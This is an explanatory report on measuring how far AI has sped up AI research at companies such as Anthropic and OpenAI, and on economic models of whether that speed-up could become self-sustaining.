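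*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. It compared repeated attempts by the same agent with the same model, over 312 runs, and found that attempts that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55). Attempts that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 experiments they were allowed, but with methods that needed less compute. However, compute use was not assigned at random, and an agent may use more because its search is already going well. The correlation was also much weaker among the attempts that used the most compute, which could reflect diminishing returns or the similarity of those attempts' compute use.

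## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The leading AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research, so any speed-up should show in their records. Those records contain several quantities that people often confuse. A researcher with AI agents might write eight times as much code as before, finish a typical task three times as fast and produce twice as much useful research, while the company's models improve only 20% faster. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a person or a team, and its size depends on which output someone measures.

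### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reports a several-fold rise per contributor since before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*.

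Anthropic calls the eightfold figure for lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. An agent may write 200 lines where a person would have written 100. Staff also give Claude jobs that they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so the fixes didn't save Anthropic that much work.

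Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate what the eightfold increase in code implies for research. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He notes that some colleagues disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

A simple version of such a calculation raises the growth factor for code to the power of coding's share of research. If that share is 40%, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.3 (8^0.4). The uplift falls to 1.7 if half of the new code is padding, and to 1.5 if there is no padding but coding is only 20% of research. An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean anything from a modest to a large gain.

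### Time per task

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, as much as possible without changing the program's results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is informative, but the 52-fold speed-up doesn't measure how much AI has sped up AI research, or even Anthropic's real training runs. A program can become 52 times as fast only if 98% of its original running time was avoidable. Engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains large models. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world gain.

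A better test of time saved is to have people do their own work with and without AI. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned the tasks of 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers' own estimates of the effect were about 40 percentage points too optimistic.

That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both 95% intervals include no effect, and the interval for the original developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

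METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because the people who benefit most from AI no longer want to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one but can't say by how much.

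Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, about their use of AI, and it published the results in May. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

The two answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. Value is the more relevant measure for AI progress, though it is harder for respondents to judge.

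Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

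### What researchers say they gain

Staff at AI companies report larger gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they did only because AI was available. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers easily overestimate such effects.

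By October, Anthropic staff were reporting a speedup of about 12 times from the company's best internal model, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. These figures came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR called them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR had made a similar complaint in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, where it also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automates all of it.

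OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation a more useful question: what would they give up for three months to keep their coding agents? The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each remaining person does about 1.7 times as much (1 / 0.6). This is far below 12 times and close to the increase in value that METR's respondents reported.

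The calculation assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size, and the choice was hypothetical. People may also dislike losing colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. But they probably think harder when given a concrete trade than when asked for a speedup multiple.

The gain also varies by task. OpenAI's agents answered 72% of technical questions successfully in October but built only 29% of the training and testing environments that researchers asked for. Traffic on an internal help channel has fallen because researchers now take their problems to agents instead, and one team has closed its staffed support sessions. This saves time for both the researchers and the people who used to answer their questions.

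### Who makes the decisions

Research output depends on the choice of questions and experiments as well as the speed of the work. When OpenAI's researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited people with all of them. But Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, researchers who work on the first stage of training described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of the ideas.

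Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026. In each, a researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Each model was given only the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

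Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would outdo researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were bad. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's. The judge was also a Claude model, although it did not favour Claude on those 127 moments.

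AI also speeds up research much more when a computer can score the result. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, whereas the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed all the experiments. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

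The choice of which ideas to pursue is much harder to score. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI agents at making that choice and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them, who works on the first stage of training, had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

### Measures of automation

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

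Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate these records, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the rise comes from the rating method.

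Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. It can also make change look more sudden than it is, because a task moves from AL3 to AL4 once Claude does "most" of it. If Claude's part in many tasks grew from 45% to 55%, the share of tasks it leads could jump even though little had changed in the laboratory.

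In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had concluded from its own measurements that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Under this definition, people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to pursue. They also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since interns need supervision too, but it means the company has not removed people from even a single working day of research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's staff rarely used agents for high-level planning.

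OpenAI's researchers who run experiments also ran a record number per person in August. They had more computing power by then as well as better agents, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

### The pace of capability gains

The effect on capability has been much smaller, at least at OpenAI. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best public models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% faster, though its researchers went from using agents occasionally to each running several workdays of agent activity per day over the same period. The 17% difference may itself come from differences between the two indices.

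Naam argues that agents do far worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. He estimates that they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR time horizons extrapolated from the ECI would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is expected, because experts who know a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but Naam points out that even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

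His finding that the horizon at OpenAI grew more slowly than METR's trend depends heavily on the success rate. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's figures for unaided success on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, with three and six hours as the typical lengths, gives these rough time horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
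| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter because success on long tasks improved most. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours, though the October figure is close to Naam's. Naam's data therefore support the view that agents are not becoming reliable very quickly, but they don't show that agents' abilities are now growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

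Anthropic has seen a larger change. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress for a sustained period, and in September 2026 the company found that it had not reached that threshold. The technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, and the one for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. METR's November estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

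Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has now crossed its threshold, but the published numbers are too uncertain to confirm this or rule it out. Progress is now an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributes about 80% of the increase to AI. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, slightly less than the threshold. But METR's range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so the true effect of AI could be above or below the threshold.

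METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be right if Anthropic spent the extra money on experiments, data and staff, in which case AI's share would be smaller than 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He promised a report from Anthropic within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026).

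### How output can jump while the pace barely moves

A large gain in researchers' output leads to a smaller gain in capability scores, for two reasons. The first is that researchers need experiment compute as well as labour. In the two-input formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, doubling research labour makes algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast.

The second loss occurs because better methods account for only part of capability growth. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods raise efficiency threefold, efficiency accounts for 42% of the gain. If efficiency then improves 1.4 times as fast while training compute grows as before, capability grows about 17% faster overall.

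| Uplift in research labour | Algorithmic progress | Pace of capability gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times | 1.9 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 12 times | 3.0 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |

With these assumptions, doubling the pace would take about a 17-fold uplift. If efficiency grows eightfold a year instead of threefold, it accounts for more of the gain, and an uplift of slightly under tenfold is enough. OpenAI's 17% matches the first row, and Anthropic's near-doubling would fit the 12-fold uplift that its staff report. Neither match is strong evidence, because nobody knows ρ and the staff estimates are probably too high. But a two- to fourfold uplift is compatible with a pace that outsiders can barely distinguish from the old trend.

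Some of the extra output also doesn't go toward improving AI capabilities. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and people review code more slowly than Claude writes it. In a sample week in July, around 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research at Anthropic went to safety work, which may be valuable without raising capability scores.

Research also takes time to affect a score. If agents help find a better training method in June, the company may use it in a training run that starts in August and release the model in November. Most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI happened after June 2026, so its effect on public models may have only begun to appear.

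## Whether faster research keeps speeding itself up

Once AI has sped up AI research, the pace could stay at its new level or keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that keeps speeding up because of AI's own contribution, with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. If the pace doubles tomorrow and stays there, the two decades to 2046 will bring 40 years' worth of progress at the recent pace. If the pace starts at today's level and doubles every five years, they will bring 75 years' worth, more than half of it in the last five years.

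### What a one-time jump achieves

Economists usually approach this question with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. How fast methods improve depends on how much research people do and on how good the methods already are:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and λ is the exponent for losses from parallel work. The number β measures how much harder improvements become as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

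growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. If β is negative, past discoveries make new ones so much easier that the yearly percentage gain rises even with a fixed number of researchers.

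When β is above 0, steady growth takes ever more research effort. The *return to research*, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. With a return of 1, a laboratory that triples its research effort every year also triples its efficiency every year.

Suppose such a laboratory suddenly gets ten times as much research done, and its effort then goes on tripling every year as before. With λ and β both at 1, its efficiency grows like this:

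| Year | Gain without the jump | Gain with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 21 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 3.9 times |
| 3 | 3 times | 3.2 times |

Right after the jump, efficiency improves ten times as fast, but the extra researchers soon use up the easier improvements. The laboratory ends up ahead by a factor of ten in efficiency, equal to about two years of progress at the old pace. That is far less than the ten years of progress every year that the argument from working speed would give if progress were proportional to research. Progress stays fast only if research effort keeps growing faster than it did before the jump.

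### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that steady progress took more and more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad has used findings like these to argue against an intelligence explosion.

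These findings are good evidence that β is above 0, so progress would slow if the research workforce stayed fixed. They are weaker evidence that it would slow if the workforce grew as the technology improved. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. The return to research was therefore close to 5, meaning about five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

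*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* disputes a different part of the argument, suggesting that research on one product may get harder only until companies replace it with a new product that still has room for improvement. Measurements for individual products would then show falling returns to research even if the economy as a whole had none. Something similar may have happened in AI, where scores rose faster after developers turned to reasoning models. But nobody knows whether another approach will be ready when the present one stops producing gains.

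### The loop through AI capability

Better methods make AI models more capable, and more capable models can do more research. Cunningham and colleagues describe each of these links by an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capability by c%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by u%. Research effort then grows in proportion to A^(uc), and the growth rate in Jones's model becomes

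growth rate of A = A^(λuc) / A^β = A^(λuc − β)

This rises along with A if λuc is larger than β. Dividing both by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) × u × c > 1

Whether research keeps speeding itself up depends on the return to research multiplied by the effect of capability on research effort and by the effect of efficiency on capability. If this product is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. If it is lower, progress slows unless people, chips or other outside inputs keep growing.

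Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, with capability defined as e^ECI. That number comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, assuming that a gain in efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 ECI points.

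They had almost no data on u, so they calculated how large it would need to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, they took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview and assumed there had been none in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and

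ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

so each point raised research effort by about 9%. The product of the three numbers is then a little under 0.6. If efficiency doubles, research effort rises by 48%, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. It therefore takes 35% longer than the last one, if nothing else changes.

### How far to trust the calibration

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Its weakest part is the estimate of how capability affects research. Staff probably overstated their uplift, and the figure is for a different model from the one used for the 16 points. The uplift also applies only to labour. If labour counts for a third of research effort, roughly the share of salaries in an older estimate of training costs, total effort rose by a factor of only 1.6, or 3% per ECI point.

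But 9% is also an average over more than a year. If all the uplift had come from the last 8 points and none from the first 8, the recent figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI now devotes far more of its research compute to coding agents, which also suggests that the company finds them more useful than before.

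In Anthropic's informal staff polls, the uplift from the newer model was 12-fold, twice the figure for Mythos 5, which would fit this view. Taken at face value, that result would put the effect above the threshold if the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5.

The paper also offers a way to estimate u from spending. It treats the effective number of machine researchers as inference compute multiplied by capability^γ. If companies spend their money efficiently, u equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15. No company publishes this share, and the estimates of γ predate today's agents.

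The return to research is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return would rise to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration.

However, the calibration's numbers have to be consistent with one another. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a c of 6.5 implies that the ECI rises by about 17 points a year, close to the observed 14 or 15. If efficiency grows tenfold, the same c implies a rise of 25 points. Lowering c to match the observed rise brings the threshold back up to about 13%. Faster algorithmic progress therefore strengthens the case for acceleration much less than it first appears to.

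Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold since agents became common, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

Finally, some better methods may help only when a company has enough training compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is efficiency. If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. AI researchers could then discover better methods faster and faster while the models stopped improving.

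### Growth spurts

The loop could also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. AI is likely to help much more with some parts of AI development than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts".

Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. When that step becomes ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making the step a hundred times as efficient raises the overall figure only to 1.98, and no improvement to that step alone can raise it to 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with computing power in place of time. While the improving step still uses a lot of computing power, each gain may help AI enough to speed up the next. Later gains save little, and progress stalls unless AI learns to improve the other step.

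A spurt also ends when a method nears its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

Spurts are most likely in work that a computer can check easily, such as making a finished model run faster. METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun gives a small example of a spurt ending. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human work on the contest costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one problem, so it doesn't show how soon agents would run out of ideas on larger models.

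Growth spurts make recent data harder to interpret. A doubled pace at Anthropic would be important, but it could come from a few tasks that agents have just become good at. A series of such spurts could still bring a lot of progress over several years.

The acceleration could also be narrow. To keep the loop going, models need to get better at AI research, but they could do so without improving much at nursing, management or laboratory chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but that a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples while people are using them.

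### If machines do all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI can do every part of AI research, assuming the number of chips then stays fixed. If a better method halves the computing power needed to run each AI researcher, a company can run twice as many copies, which doubles its research labour even if each copy is no more capable. Cunningham and colleagues leave these extra copies out of their main calculation.

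If research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, progress accelerates whenever the return to research, r, is above 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, while the workforce has doubled. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
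|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to its estimate for image recognition, which it considers closest to today's leading AI. But that estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so it doesn't rule out a slowdown.

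The paper's examples assume that software quality doubles in the first month after full automation. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. The paper compares this gain very roughly to a year's total improvement in leading AI systems today. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and they keep getting shorter until software approaches some limit.

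A second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), adds such a limit and adjusts the image-recognition estimate for conditions after full automation:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the first stage of training | 4 |
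| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers arrive to suit new methods | 1.7 |
| Researchers have already found many of the easy improvements | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgement calls, and the conclusion depends on them. Forethought doubles r because more efficient training also makes models more capable. If that factor were 1.5 instead of 2 and the other steps still scaled r by the same factors, the final value would be 0.9, and progress would slow down. Forethought's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes this possibility.

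The simulation also needs to know how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation. As in its interviews with AI researchers, Forethought assumes 30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its formula gives equal weight to labour and compute, with no ceiling on what extra labour can do (ρ = 0), and a λ of 0.6 for parallel work:

30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 15

The first factor accounts for the extra copies and the second for their speed. With a ρ of −0.2, the same workforce would make software progress about 7.5 times as fast. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

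The limit on software progress is the most speculative input. Forethought guesses that the first fully automated researchers will take about ten thousand times as much computation to train as a person's brain uses over a lifetime of learning. It then considers how much more efficiently AI could learn than the brain does. For example, people see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Forethought puts the limit at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, and notes that efficiency gains this large would be much larger than any on record.

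The simulation draws values for these inputs at random many times. It gives these chances:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought concludes that AI progress over a year could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace and might average more than 10 times that pace. It rules out an average of 30 times the recent pace unless researchers find a fundamentally new approach to AI.

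The first jump accounts for much of this. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays that fast, a year brings eight years of software progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so those eight years count as four years of AI progress. Its formula also gives about four years when every input is set to its median. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last, and r falls below 1 within several months as software approaches its limit. Feedback matters much more when r starts high and the limit is far away.

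### The time it takes to train new models

Many improvements don't help until a company trains a new model with them. If methods improve twice as fast, the company will want new models twice as often, so each training run has to take half as long. On the same chips, that halves the number of calculations in each run, and the company needs one doubling of efficiency just to make up for the loss and get an equally good model.

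In a typical accelerating case, Forethought estimates that the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings in software quality, or every six when retraining is included. This hardly changes the results. The chance of at least 3 years of progress in one year rises from 56% to 57%, and the chance of at least 10 years rises from 17% to 19%. These chances rise even though retraining slows the acceleration, because the same adjustment also makes progress slow down more gently near the limit, when the company can take longer over each training run.

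The adjustment assumes that better methods can always shorten a training run. Once the pace had doubled three times, a three-month run would have to take 11 days. If the steps that must happen in sequence take at least a month, the company could train at most twelve generations of models a year. Progress could still be very fast, but it would come from larger gains per generation or from improvements that don't need a new model, such as better software around an existing one.

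### Loops that strengthen one another

Davidson and colleagues consider several fields of research together. Two fields that would each slow down on their own can accelerate if they help each other. Suppose 1% better software increases the yearly improvement in software by 0.6%, and 1% better hardware increases it by 0.5%. Suppose also that the yearly improvement in hardware increases by 0.6% with 1% better hardware and by 0.5% with 1% better software. If both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each grows by 1.1%. That is more than 1%, so both fields accelerate.

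They also include an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, where machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

A result of infinity means that the model has no effective limit on technology, so the six years are better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a date. The economists also describe the simulation as simple. But it shows that acceleration is possible even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' version with economic feedback, the strengths of the loops add up. If the loop through AI research has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops need to add only 0.44 to reach a total of 1. The economic loops work more slowly, though, because someone has to build the extra chips and power stations.

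### Why the answers differ

| Analysis | Who does the research | Computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, calibration | People with today's AI | Fixed | Feedback too weak to sustain acceleration, but growing |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Machines | Fixed | Acceleration plausible |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Machines | Fixed | 3 years of progress in one likely, 10 unlikely |
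| Davidson and colleagues | Machines in software, 5% of tasks elsewhere | Grows with the economy | Growth becomes infinite within six years |

The largest difference is the share of research that machines do. While people still do part of the work, their part limits how far better AI can raise research effort. Once machines do all of it, every gain in efficiency adds researchers. Feedback can therefore be too weak to keep research accelerating today but strong enough later, so the calibration for 2025 and 2026 can't establish what would happen after full automation.

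In the analyses that assume full automation, limits on software determine whether the result is a few extraordinary years or endless acceleration. Whether progress speeds up at all depends on the return to research, and Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 and Forethought's median of 1.2 are both too close to the threshold to settle this with confidence. Both estimates are also based on a period when people did the research and had more computing power every year. If that growth in computing power contributed more to past progress than the estimates assume, the return with fixed chips is lower, and the initial speedup would probably fade.

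## The supply of chips, electricity and money

Better software can improve AI only up to a limit on the same chips. In Forethought's simulation, that limit was equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, and automated researchers might reach it within a few calendar years. Any further progress before 2046 would have to come from more or better chips.

The growth rate of computing power also matters a lot over twenty years. Training compute will reach more than 10 trillion times today's level by 2046 if it keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, but about 840 times if it grows 1.4-fold a year. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points, so the faster growth would add about 195 points and the slower growth about 44, before any gain from better methods. At the recent pace, gains of that size would take 13 years and three years respectively.

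### Better methods that need more compute

Slower growth in computing power could also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. The 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year implies that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements produced that gain.

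In one study, researchers trained small language models, removed individual improvements, and measured how much more compute the weakened models needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, raise the total to about 76, far below the factor of 22,000.

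The missing gains appear at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models, at several sizes. To reach a modest score, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute. To reach a better score, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gives much larger gains:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
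|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6 times |
| Together | About 3,360 times |

The first two improvements account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both became more valuable as training runs grew. Each tenfold increase in training compute roughly doubles a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM. At the historical growth rate of compute, that advantage grows by about 63% a year even without new inventions, but it would stop growing if compute did.

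Small trials would also hide much of the value of such methods, some of which might even make a small model worse, so automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could reject them.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and it can't show how much researchers short of chips would gain by looking for methods that suit small training runs.

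### What a slowdown would do to the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon. It assumes that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves according to Jones's model. It also makes the much stronger assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research, so extra researchers add nothing.

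In Jones's model, efficiency eventually grows at the rate of its inputs multiplied by the return to research, λ/β. If training compute and experiment compute grow together,

growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here e is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The horizon and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that e was constant. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of training compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

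They estimated e at 0.454 and took a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the horizon would double about every six months, close to the seven months that METR first measured. If compute grew at half that rate on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.1-fold a year, the horizon would take about a year to double.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, which may indicate diminishing returns.

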